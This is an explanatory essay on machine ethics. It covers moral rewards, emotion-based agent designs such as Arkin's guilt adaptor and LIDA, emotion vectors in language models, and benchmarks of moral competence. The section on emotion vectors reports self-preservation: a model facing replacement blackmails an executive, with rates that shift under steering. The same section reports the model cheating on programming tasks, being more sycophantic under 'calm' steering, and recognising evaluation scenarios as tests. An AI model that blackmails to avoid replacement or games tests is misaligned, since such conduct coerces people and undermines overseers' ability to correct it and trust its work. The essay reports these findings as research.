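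The designer's choice is just as decisive when the norms are all respectable. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, built 98 small simulated dilemmas for testing agents against ranked norms, and found that standard methods for training safe agents had important limitations. In one dilemma, a trolley will kill five people. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley so that it kills three others, or push a bystander in front of it. Rosen and colleagues' formula gives the higher-ranked norm 200 times the weight of the lower one, which produces these scores out of 1:

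| | Avoiding personal harm ranks first | Minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| **Divert the trolley** | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| **Push the bystander** | 0.004 | 0.796 |

A ranking that someone chose before the test determines whether an agent that pushes the bystander gets the best score or the worst. An agent that learns to score well shows how to satisfy that ranking, but its success gives nobody a reason to adopt the ranking.

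Experiments like these can still count against a norm. They give anyone who wants agents to cooperate without rewarding exploiters a good reason not to rely solely on a penalty for defecting against cooperators. But this reason applies only to people who already have those goals, and training the agents did not show that the goals are worthwhile.

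## Architectures with emotions built in

A moral reward shapes an agent's habits over thousands of rounds of training, but an emotion can change what the agent does within minutes. Guilt, for example, might make a careless driver slow down for the rest of a journey. Several researchers have designed agents with emotions that work this way, and others have looked for something similar in language models that were not designed to have emotions.

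### From an event to a change in behaviour

In most of these designs, the agent's appraisal of an event sets a variable that represents the strength of an emotion. The variable then changes another part of the program, such as what the agent attends to, which actions it may choose or how much it learns from the event.

Suppose a hospital uses a robot cart to deliver medicine. After every collision, the cart's software raises its guilt level, G, by the amount of harm done. Once G reaches 5, the cart may no longer drive fast, and once G reaches 10, the cart must stop until a staff member inspects it.

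| Event | Harm | Guilt level G | What the cart may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start of the day** | – | 0 | Drive fast or slowly |
| **Scrapes a wall** | 1 | 1 | Drive fast or slowly |
| **Bumps a visitor** | 4 | 5 | Drive slowly |
| **Knocks a patient over** | 6 | 11 | Wait for an inspection |

Here guilt limits the cart's choices. A designer could also make guilt affect the cart's attention or learning. The cart could scan for people more often as G rises, or raise its learning rate α after a collision so that its behavior changes faster.

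The appraisal is harder to get right than its effects. This cart would gain 6 points even if the patient had walked into it from behind, because the software measures harm but not responsibility. People usually feel less guilty about harm they couldn't have prevented, so a better appraisal would have to account for the cause of the collision.

### Feelings in LIDA

LIDA, the model of human cognition in which coalitions of processes compete for attention, gives feelings a much wider role. In Wallach and colleagues' 2010 account of moral decisions, feelings are the agent's basic source of motivation. Each feeling has its own node in a network that also contains nodes for objects, situations and actions. Distress at running out of air and relief at taking a breath, for example, are separate nodes. A feeling's node is always either positive or negative, and its activation represents the feeling's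 current strength.

Suppose a care robot based on LIDA is carrying a patient's lunch when it passes a room where someone has fallen. The design would handle this in roughly the following steps:

1. The robot's perceptual memory recognises a person on the floor, which also activates a node for alarm.
2. Every node with enough activation enters a workspace, where the program adds memories of similar events and builds a model of the situation.
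3. Small programs called attention codelets form coalitions from parts of this model. One coalition links the fallen person with alarm, and another is about the lunch getting cold. The feeling helps the first coalition win.
4. LIDA broadcasts the winning coalition to the rest of the system. Procedural memory contains templates that each pair an action with a context and an expected result. Templates that fit the situation, such as calling a nurse or lifting the patient, become candidates, and the program selects one.
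5. The broadcast also updates the agent's memories, so the event can affect what it notices and does next time.

*Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) suggests that attention codelets could bring rules into the same competition. For example, a codelet might draw attention to the rule against moving an injured person, and the robot would then deliberate over many of these cycles before acting.

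The most interesting claim in this account is that many moral decisions need no special moral machinery, because the same processes that make every other choice also decide whether to go to lunch or help a fallen patient. The researchers have not tested this claim. IDA, the earlier program that LIDA extends, did run, and it found new postings for US Navy sailors finishing a tour of duty. By 2010, parts of LIDA were running and others existed only as designs. Wallach and colleagues accepted that nobody could tell without building and testing a complete LIDA whether it would show enough moral acumen.

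Whether the robot stops for the patient depends on untested details, namely how strongly a fall activates alarm and how that compares with the pull of its current task. The design includes these values but doesn't specify them. Wallach and colleagues also put positive and negative feelings on one scale, which they admit may be too simple.

### Guilt in an armed robot

Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam built a guilt mechanism for military robots and described a prototype in *An ethical adaptor* (2009). *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) gives a fuller account. In their software, an "ethical governor" checks each attack against the laws of war before the robot fires, and an "ethical adaptor" restricts the robot's weapons if an attack does more harm than expected.

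The governor works without emotion. In one simulation, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it has permission to attack. The governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a protected cultural site, then reports the reason to the human commander.

The adaptor starts after an attack. The robot estimates how many civilians and friendly soldiers it has killed and how much civilian property it has damaged, then compares this with its forecast. If the damage exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, guilt increases by

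a(β − θ)

where β is the weighted sum of the harms, θ is a threshold set for each robot, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for more important missions. Criticism from human operators can also increase guilt. It never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides the system.

Arkin and colleagues simulated a robot helicopter that bombs an enemy unit after forecasting no harm to civilians. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The calculation uses θ = 0 and these weights:

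| Type of harm | Amount | Weight | Contribution to β |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Friendly casualties** | 0 | Infinite | 0 |
| **Civilian deaths** | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Level of civilian deaths beyond what the target justified** | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| **Level of building damage beyond what the target justified** | 1 | 25 | 25 |

The total is 77, and with a = 0.75 the robot's guilt rises to 57.75. Each class of weapon switches off at its own threshold, starting with the most destructive. A second attack with the same results would raise guilt to 115.5, above the maximum of 100, and the robot would lose all its weapons but could still carry out reconnaissance.

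Arkin and colleagues stress that these numbers are arbitrary and offer the simulation only as a proof of concept. The structure of the calculation deserves more scrutiny. Self-assessment adds guilt only when the damage is worse than the robot predicted, so two correctly predicted civilian deaths would add none. The same mistake also adds less guilt on a more important mission, only 19.25 points at a = 0.25. A soldier might accept that an important target justified the deaths and still feel terrible about them.

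A common objection is that guilt comes too late. *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, an article from the technology think tank IEET, points out that the software activates only after the weapon has committed an atrocity. The governor partly addresses this, since its job is to prevent unlawful attacks. But people also hold back because they expect to feel guilty, and the adaptor has no equivalent. After the first mistake, it removes the bomb to limit the damage of the next one, but it doesn't correct the forecasting that went wrong.

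Arkin and colleagues also wanted to include compassion but found too few models of it to work from. They argued that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war already exhibits compassion, because those laws protect civilians and the wounded. This argument confuses moral performance with moral competence. Such a robot might treat a wounded enemy as a compassionate soldier would, but only because a rule requires it.

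### Adding affect to match human answers

In 2012, Matthijs Pontier, Guy Widdershoven and Johan Hoorn presented Moral Coppélia, an attempt to reproduce human judgements of the trolley cases. It combines a reasoning module that weighs moral duties, such as avoiding harm and respecting autonomy, with Silicon Coppélia, an existing model of emotional responses. The combined system reproduced the difference between people's answers to the switch and footbridge cases, which the reasoning module could not do alone.

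Counting lives alone favours the sacrifice in both cases. To match most people's answers, the emotional component has to outweigh the lives saved when the act involves pushing a man, but not when it involves flipping a switch.

Pontier and colleagues did compare their system with a version that lacked the emotion, but they already knew which answers they wanted to reproduce. Many other additions could also produce different answers to the two cases. Crockett's theory, for example, distinguishes them using learned and automatic reactions. The match also leaves the normative question open, because the system would give the same answers whether the emotional component represented a good reason not to use someone's body as a tool or a prejudice against touching people.

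### Starting from a body's needs

In all these designs, somebody decides in advance what counts as bad. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, proposed that a robot's values should instead grow out of its own bodily needs and its experience with others. They listed seven competences that it would require:

- internal values based on the state of its own body, including simulated hormones
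- moral principles that develop through interaction, much as a child's do
- social emotions that work in the same way as simpler ones like fear
- an ability to learn those emotions by watching others
- an understanding of causes and responsibility
- an ability to anticipate the consequences of actions
- an ability to infer what others are trying to do

In their main scenario, a robot watches one agent hit another, who cries out. The robot should work out who caused the harm, respond with something like anger or compassion, and reproach or stop the attacker.

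The proposal describes each emotion with four numbers, for hope, fear, frustration and relief. Hope and fear are expectations of something good or bad, respectively, while frustration and relief arise when the expected event doesn't happen. A state's overall pleasantness is hope plus relief minus fear minus frustration. On this account, shame is a kind of fear because it is an expectation of social punishment, such as contempt, and pride is the expectation of praise.

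This makes shame simple enough to program, but it ties shame to what other people will do. A robot certain that nobody would discover its theft would expect no contempt and have no shame. Among thieves who admired a clever robbery, it might be proud. Balkenius and colleagues want the robot to internalise the values of the people around it, which could make its reactions persist when nobody is watching, but it would still acquire whatever values those people had.

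In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) built much simpler agents with bodily needs and tested them properly. Each agent has an energy level to maintain. Its "drive" measures how far the agent is from its preferred state, and the agent gets a reward whenever the drive falls.

In their simplest environment, one agent, the Possessor, controls all the food. At every step it either eats or passes food to a partner who has no other way to eat. Each agent's energy is high or low, and without food a high level has a 10% chance of dropping at each step. The drive is 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor, running each 20 times:

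- In the "none" version, it responds only to its own energy.
- In the "cognitive" version, it can also see its partner's energy level.
- In the "affective" version, it can't see that level, but half of its partner's drive is added to its own.
- In the "full" version, it has both the information and the added drive.

The "affective" and "full" versions learned to share food, and both agents survived for long periods. The "none" and "cognitive" versions rarely shared. The affective version passed food very often because it couldn't see when its partner needed it, while the full version learned to help mainly when its partner's energy was low.

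A Possessor with high energy and a hungry partner has a combined drive of about 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.55. Passing food lowers this to about 0.08, a gain of 1.47. By not eating, the Possessor also takes a 10% risk of running low itself, which raises its drive by about 0.29 on average, so sharing is clearly worthwhile. Without the added drive from its partner's hunger, the Possessor would gain nothing from sharing and would still take the risk.

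Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two environments where agents had to move around. In one of them, an accident could leave either agent unable to move until its partner fed it. Agents without the coupling still didn't learn to help, even though they might need help themselves later. With the coupling, an agent fetched food for its injured partner and got it moving again.

Real agents can't read each other's energy levels directly, so in a further experiment each agent displayed an outward "expression" that depended on its energy. The Possessor learned how its own expression related to its own energy, then used what it had learned to read its partner's expression. The table shows how many steps both agents survived on average in an environment where the Possessor had to carry the food to its partner. It gives two results where Yoshida and Man tested two ways of presenting the expression.

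| | Sees partner's expression | Drive coupled to partner's | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learned to interpret expressions** | 356 and 342 | 2,147 | 2,625 and 2,812 |
| **Never learned to interpret them** | 368 and 295 | 1,628 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

In the bottom row, agents often helped even when a random, untrained network interpreted the expressions, though results varied widely between runs. Yoshida and Man could not fully explain this surprising result. It means that helping in this environment didn't always require an accurate reading of the partner's condition.

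This experiment is the clearest comparison in this area of an artificial agent with and without an emotion, and it shows that seeing a need doesn't by itself motivate an agent to meet it. But the coupling closely resembles a moral reward. Adding half the partner's drive to the agent's own has much the same effect as adding the opponent's payoff did for the utilitarian agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The experiment shows that agents will learn to help if someone makes helping benefit them, but not how such a coupling could arise.

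A coupled agent also helps in order to reduce its own distress. Someone upset by a stranger's crying can reduce their own distress by comforting the stranger or by leaving the room. Yoshida and Man's Possessor had no option equivalent to leaving.

### Emotion vectors in a language model

Today's language models have no emotion variable programmed into them, but they may need to represent emotions to predict human writing, because a desperate character acts differently from a calm one. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic looked for such representations in one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*).

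As a model reads and writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The team had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They then averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions to get what they called an emotion vector. Researchers can "steer" the model towards an emotion by adding its vector to the activations while the model is working, or away from it by subtracting the vector, without changing the text the model reads.

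In one test, the model acted as a company's email assistant. It discovered that the company would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The table shows how often the model resorted to blackmail.

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| **None** | 22% |
| **Towards "desperate"** | 72% |
| **Away from "calm"** | 66% |
| **Away from "desperate" or towards "calm"** | 0% |

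The team used an early version of the model for this test because the released version too often recognised the scenario as a test and never blackmailed anyone. The 22% figure therefore doesn't apply to the released version.

In another test, the model faced seven programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. Its rate of cheating rose from about 5% under strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% under strong steering towards it. In one example, the steered model cheated without any sign of desperation in its writing, so a model's writing may not reveal what is influencing it.

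Other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but with extreme anger the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Steering away from "nervous" increased it, and the model expressed few moral reservations about it. Steering towards "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating but made the model more likely to agree with users when it should have corrected them.

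These changes in conduct are large, and the facts of the situation stayed the same, so the vectors clearly affect more than the tone of the model's writing. The results are weaker evidence about how much the emotions matter without steering. Sofroniew and colleagues compared six versions of the blackmail scenario, running each 50 times, and found that the "desperate" vector tended to be more active in versions that led to more blackmail. That fits their account, but six versions are not many, and the scenarios may have differed in other ways that affected both the vector's activity and the rate of blackmail.

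In a different setting, emotions of ordinary strength had little effect. *Social Priors* (2026) compared prosocial and antisocial versions of another model, Qwen3-32B, which differed in how active their emotion directions were. Steering the models by up to four times that difference changed the amount of money they transferred in trust tests by at most $0.13, though stronger steering had larger effects.

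A vector may also not do what its name suggests. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) reports that vectors built for two rival ethical frameworks moved the model's scores in the same direction, although written instructions moved them apart. Vectors for tones of voice worked as labelled. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steering towards forgiveness made models' play look more forgiving, but steering away from it sometimes had the same effect. The opposite effects of "desperate" and "calm" make it unlikely that Sofroniew and colleagues were merely disrupting their model, but they don't prove that each vector contains only one emotion.

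*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar structure in three open models, which arrange emotions by how pleasant and how intense they are, as people do. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026), Sun, Li and colleagues steered a small model, Qwen3-8B, along those two dimensions and a third, the sense of being in control. They found that strengthening an emotion did not consistently improve or worsen results, and that certain emotional states improved both problem solving and safety.

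Emotional language alone is a poor guide to behaviour. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), language models played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could apologise and pay compensation. A Mistral model apologised in all 30 trials of one kind and promised to rebuild trust, but often defected afterwards. After exploiting a cooperative partner, GPT-5.5 paid compensation in 29 of 30 trials, and both players cooperated after every payment. The payments didn't necessarily cause the cooperation, but they were a better guide than apologies to which models went on to cooperate, as one would expect from Rosenstock's doubts about free apologies.

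### Do the vectors amount to emotions?

Sofroniew and colleagues say that their model has "functional emotions" but don't claim that it feels anything. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think even this claim is too strong. For them, an emotion must reorganise how the agent processes information, though it doesn't require feelings or a body. Fear, for example, narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. In their view, the vectors influence the model's output in the same way as any other feature of the context.

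They also doubt that a consistent vector for fear is good evidence of fear. In human brains, the same emotion produces different patterns of activity from one instance to the next, so a stable pattern looks to them more like a learned concept. Someone can know what desperation is without being desperate, as when a relaxed novelist writes a frantic character.

The comparison with a novelist is limited because a language model can commit blackmail as well as describe it, by sending the email it writes. If a representation of desperation makes it do so, that representation has at least one of the effects of real desperation.

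Goldenberg and Gross are more convincing when they ask for evidence about processing, but they conclude too quickly that nothing is reorganised. The network does perform a computation of fixed structure at each step, as they argue, but which parts of the text most influence the next word depends on the current activations. An emotion vector could therefore narrow the model's attention without changing that structure. Researchers could steer a model towards fear and measure whether threatening parts of a document gain influence at the expense of the rest, and for how long. A positive result would provide much of the evidence that Goldenberg and Gross ask for.

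### Machines without emotions

In *Software sans Emotions but with Ethical Discernment*, the computer scientist Luís Moniz Pereira argues that moral software doesn't need human-like emotions. He starts from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. On this view, if guilt matters because it leads people to apologise and cooperate again, then a program that follows the same strategy has what matters about guilt.

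Pereira supports this with evolutionary game models in which agents recognise each other's intentions, make commitments, take revenge, apologise and forgive. In one, apologising resolved conflicts only if the apologiser gave up enough payoff, and agents who had made a prior commitment to each other gave up much more when they apologised. None of the agents had a body or feelings. Pereira modelled moral reasoning within a single agent using logic programs that compare possible actions and work out what would have happened otherwise.

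The usual reason for building in emotions is that people's moral motivation depends on them. Someone who knows that an act is wrong may still do it if they don't care. Arkin and colleagues note that philosophers and psychologists regard guilt as a critical motivator of moral behaviour. Blair's account of psychopathy, which starts from a weak reaction to other people's distress, also supports this view.

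This is a good argument about people, but it doesn't refute Pereira. Yoshida and Man's cognitive agents could detect their partner's hunger but did nothing about it, which shows that an agent needs a motive as well as information. The motive that worked was a term in an equation. A designer could call that term empathy or a second goal without changing the agent's behavior. By Pereira's standard, the term would count as an emotion in the only sense that matters, so the dispute is partly about what to call such variables.

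The disagreement is partly substantive, because emotions may help people notice what is morally important before they have reasoned about it, as alarm does in the design for LIDA. Pereira's agents don't have to do this, because the modeller has already reduced each situation to a few labelled moves. Their success therefore doesn't show that software without emotions could notice, for example, that a quiet patient in a hospital corridor was frightened.

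Running the same agent with and without the emotion could settle some of this, but few researchers have done so. Yoshida and Man made this comparison, "Moral Coppélia" reports one too, and researchers who steer language models can change one vector at a time. Arkin and colleagues demonstrated guilt in their robot but did not compare it with an alternative that lacked guilt. The moral version of LIDA and the robot with seven competences remained proposals.

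An even better comparison would test Arkin's helicopter against one that has no guilt variable and simply loses its largest remaining weapon after every bad forecast. If the two protected civilians equally well, the guilt variable would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary safety rule.

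## Tests that separate right verdicts from right reasons

Delphi's high accuracy didn't show whether it had responded to the right considerations or to words that often accompany disapproval. Small changes to a case can distinguish these possibilities. Suppose two programs both condemn a father for reading his daughter's secret diary, one responding to the invasion of privacy and the other to the word "secret".

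| The case | Program that responds to privacy | Program that responds to "secret" |
|---|---|---|
| **He reads her secret diary** | Wrong | Wrong |
| **He reads her secret diary on a Tuesday** | Wrong | Wrong |
| **He reads the notebook she hides from him** | Wrong | Fine |
| **He reads her secret diary because she asked him to** | Fine | Wrong |

The programs agree on the first two cases, so a test made up of cases like those couldn't tell them apart.

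### The moral Turing test and its critics

The moral Turing test can't separate these two programs either. Allen, Varner and Zinser first considered having a judge question a human and a machine about morality. They then switched to giving the judge descriptions of their acts, without the reasons for them, because talking well about morality is different from behaving well.

They also described a comparative version, in which the judge decides which of the two is morally better, not which is human. In a similar test, reported in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 US adults rate moral evaluations by people and by the language model GPT-4, without telling them which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. They found its explanations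 convincing, but a convincing explanation doesn't reveal why the model reached its verdict.

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, objected that a test based on imitation rewards deception and can be passed with poor reasoning. They preferred verification, for which designers should make a system's decisions transparent and base them explicitly on norms, so that others can check them. This suits a program like Arkin's ethical governor, which reports the rule that blocked an attack. Verification is much harder to apply to a language model, which has no list of norms to inspect. The test still has defenders, including Bohn in *The Moral Turing Test*.

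### Performance and competence

In February 2026, Julia Haas, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. They argued that existing tests measure only moral performance, which means producing appropriate outputs, and not moral competence, which also requires producing them for the right reasons. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site at the university of co-author Joshua May, they think competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. Nobody can test a model on every case it will meet, but a model that responds to the right considerations is more likely to handle new cases well.

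Haas and colleagues call the first of their three challenges the facsimile problem, because a model may only be imitating moral reasoning from its training data. As *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains, nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in that answer. Haas and colleagues therefore want questions that are not in any model's training data and that penalize guessing. One of their examples involves an unusual family created by artificial insemination. A model that only matched patterns might condemn the arrangement as incest, even though no relatives had sex.

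Another challenge is that moral situations have many dimensions. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not when you are planning a surprise party. Other details, such as the day of the week, make no difference. The proposed tests would change such details one at a time and check that only the relevant ones affect the answer. They would also vary the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

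The last challenge is pluralism, since moral norms vary between cultures and between areas of life. Haas and colleagues suggest a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Pluralism also complicates the other tests, because people disagree about which details are relevant. For example, only some communities think a couple's religions matter to whether they should marry. A researcher who marks a model down for mentioning religion has taken a side, so even a test of competence needs a normative standard.

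The tests in this section measure only whether a model responds to the right considerations, and they don't establish whether its verdicts are justified. Some philosophers would require more for moral competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models don't have it.

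### What researchers had been testing

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowdworkers or experts. Only 33 asked models to justify their verdicts, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. Three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

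Snoswell and colleagues objected to treating a reference standard as the truth, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. Combining their judgements can also produce an inconsistent set of views, even if each person's views are consistent.

Their other main complaint was that almost every study gave models cases with the relevant facts already picked out. A typical case might say that a doctor has enough medicine for only one of two patients, and leave out irrelevant details such as the colour of the walls. Someone facing a real situation has to work out alone which facts matter.

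### Burying the relevant facts

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested how much this packaging helps. They asked six language models and 22 members of the public to respond to 12 published moral cases. Each respondent had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers on these five dimensions.

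In a second experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished stories with irrelevant details and no morally loaded language. They added answers from professional philosophers and recruited 586 new assessors. The table lists the statistically significant differences between the models and the public.

| | Published cases: better than the public | New stories: worse than the public |
|---|---|---|
| **Identifying relevant features** | GPT-4o (0.33), o1 (0.24), DeepSeek V3 (0.17), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.14) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.35), Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.21), DeepSeek V3 (−0.14) |
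| **Weighing them** | GPT-4o (0.28), o1 (0.25), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.18) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.34), Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.17) |
| **Explaining why they matter** | GPT-4o (0.18) | None |
| **Reaching a conclusion** | Llama 3.3 (0.20) | None |
| **Saying what else to find out** | DeepSeek V3 (0.22), Llama 3.3 (0.20), GPT-4o (0.17), Gemini 1.5 Flash (0.16) | None |

The numbers are the log-odds that an assessor would prefer the model's answer. A value of 0.33 means a chance of about 58%, and −0.35 means about 41%. The reversal is modest, and GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 were never significantly worse than the public.

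The experiments also don't show what caused the reversal, because the new stories differed from the published cases in several ways. Irrelevant details may have worsened the models' answers, or the models may have done better on the published cases because those were in their training data. The human answers were also stronger than "the public" suggests, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer.

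The philosophers did no better than the public on any dimension. Ordinary people may reason about such cases as well as philosophers do, or the assessors, who were also ordinary people, may have been unable to recognise better reasoning. If the assessors couldn't recognise it, their ratings of the models also mean less. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are now several generations old.

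### Rewording a case

A more direct test keeps the moral content of a case and changes everything else. Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022) did this with models that had scored better than people on sets of ethical questions. Kilov and colleagues report that simple rewording was enough to reverse the models' verdicts. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) asked models to identify the morals of fables. The best models rejected their own answers about 20% of the time when the researchers framed the choice differently, and models designed to reason before answering were no more consistent.

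In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added short, unrelated passages before the unchanged cases, such as passages about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. In hard dilemmas, these passages changed the probability that a model would choose a given option by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points.

The passages also affected easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the moral option by about 30 percentage points, but the drop relative to neutral passages was never more than about 9 points. Most of Llama's drop therefore came from adding any irrelevant text, rather than from the text's mood.

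Mood mattered far more when Gemma 3 4B judged other people's behaviour in situations from Delphi's training data. Unpleasant passages made it 53 points more likely to call an act wrong than neutral passages did. These effects are large, but three of the four models in the text experiments were very small, and the fourth was GPT-4.1.

### Results from newer models

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, repeated the distraction test on eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without irrelevant stories, details or earlier chats. A separate program scored how similar the lists were in meaning, with 1 being identical. Lists for the same case with and without the distractions averaged 0.80 to 0.86, while lists for unrelated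 cases scored 0.57 to 0.69.

This is encouraging, but an average can hide an important omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of a clean case, and nine reappear in the noisy version with a score of 0.86 each. If the tenth disappears and its closest match scores 0.61, the average falls only to 0.835, even if the missing feature should have decided the case. Kilov and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could get a perfect score by giving the same generic list every time.

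*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) challenged a pessimistic result from MoReBench, a test that scores models' analyses of dilemmas against criteria written by philosophers. Zhu and Lazar judged that 44% of the criteria were more specific than the test's instructions allowed. After they had other language models rewrite those criteria, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

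Zhu and Lazar also asked the models to write their own criteria. Three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. But Mistral 7B, a much smaller and older model, covered 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because Mistral did so well, the test probably measures how many considerations a model can list, which is only a small part of moral reasoning. They accept that their results don't settle whether models reach their verdicts for the right reasons.

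Listing considerations is also different from weighing them. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2, choose the worse of two wrongs, such as physically harming someone or being disloyal. If a model weighs such wrongs consistently, its choices must fit a ranking. No ranking fits if it chooses harm as worse than disloyalty, disloyalty as worse than desecration, and desecration as worse than harm.

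Each model faced 12 sets of choices, covering six levels of severity with the options in both orders. The choices fitted a single ranking in only 36 of the 60 sets. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or where the choices failed to fit one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one comparison, it moved physical harm from Grok's worst wrong to its second least bad. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, but its results stayed the same in only three of its six comparisons.

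When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across the 12 sets, four of the five models seemed to share nearly the same ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Most people in an earlier study had put the same wrongs first and last. But the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets, so a researcher who saw only the averages would have credited the models with stable, humanlike values.

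The models that Wasson and colleagues tested had to answer immediately, whereas those in Kilov's 2026 study could reason at length first. The two results could mean that current models identify the relevant considerations but weigh them inconsistently, or only that models do better when they can reason before answering. Giving models that reason first the same choices that Wasson and colleagues used would help to decide between these explanations.

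### Do the stated reasons produce the verdict?

None of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues tested whether a model's justification was what had led to its verdict, and there are signs that it often isn't. MINT Lab's review of the field, *Language Model Moral Competence*, describes a 2025 study in which Samway and colleagues gave more than 50 models 640 versions of the trolley problem. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and more to consequences when they explained it afterwards, so at least some of the explanations must have left out part of what produced the verdict.

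The method in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* tests a model's stated reasons by asking critical questions about each step of its argument, on the assumption that an imitation of reasoning will fail under questioning. However, a fluent model might defend a reason well even if that reason played no part in its verdict.

A test that changes the case is harder to pass without relying on the right reason. If a model condemns a father for reading his daughter's diary because she hadn't agreed to it, researchers can add her agreement and change nothing else. If the model still condemns him but gives a new reason, its original reason probably didn't produce the verdict.

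### People misreport their reasons too

People often can't give the true reasons for their verdicts either. If Cushman's theory of moral learning is even partly right, someone who condemns pushing the man off the footbridge and cites respect for life is leaving out a learned dislike of pushing people. Irrelevant things also affect people. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less so. Wasson and colleagues note that the order of options can reverse people's moral choices.

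People and language models are both consistent only to a degree. According to MINT Lab, the abstract values that people endorsed accounted for only 17% to 38% of the variation in their judgements of concrete cases. For GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both old models, the figure was 1% to 10%.

It is therefore more reasonable to require that a machine's verdicts change with the relevant facts, and not with irrelevant ones, than to demand that it report its reasons perfectly. Researchers can test people in the same way. Snoswell and colleagues propose a similar standard, based on what people in a diverse society expect of one another. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. On this view, stated reasons matter largely because they tell others what to expect next time, so a reason from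 a person or a machine is useless for that purpose if it has no effect on the next verdict.

Some uses justify holding a machine to a higher standard than a person. A model shared by many hospitals would repeat the same mistake in all of them, whereas different doctors make different mistakes. If such a model helped to allocate organs for transplant, the hospitals would need to know that the order in which patients were listed didn't affect which patient it ranked first, even though that order might sometimes sway a tired doctor.

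## Whether explaining a moral judgement can justify it

A researcher might know exactly why people condemn an act and still have to ask whether it is wrong. Testing a model has the same limit. For example, a hospital that checks whether the order of its patient list affects a model's choice of who gets an organ has already decided that the order shouldn't matter, and no test of the model could show whether that decision is right.

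### Hume's gap

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be, without explaining the step. For models of moral judgement, the complaint becomes a short argument:

1. An explanation of a moral judgement consists of descriptive claims, such as how the judgement arose, who shares it and what effects it has.
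2. Descriptive claims alone never entail that an act is right or wrong.
3. So an explanation can justify a moral judgement only with the help of a normative premise.

Two people could agree on every fact about how a moral judgement arose and still disagree about whether it is right, without contradicting themselves. Logicians can derive a statement containing "ought" from a purely factual one, since "grass is green" entails "either grass is green or you ought to lie", but nobody could use a conclusion like that to decide what to do.

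The gap doesn't show that moral judgements are unjustified. As Railton (2017) points out in *Moral Learning*, Hume thought that beliefs about causes also go beyond the evidence. However often people have seen fire burn paper, it doesn't follow logically that the next fire will. In both cases people have to add something to what they observe, so it matters whether what they add is any good.

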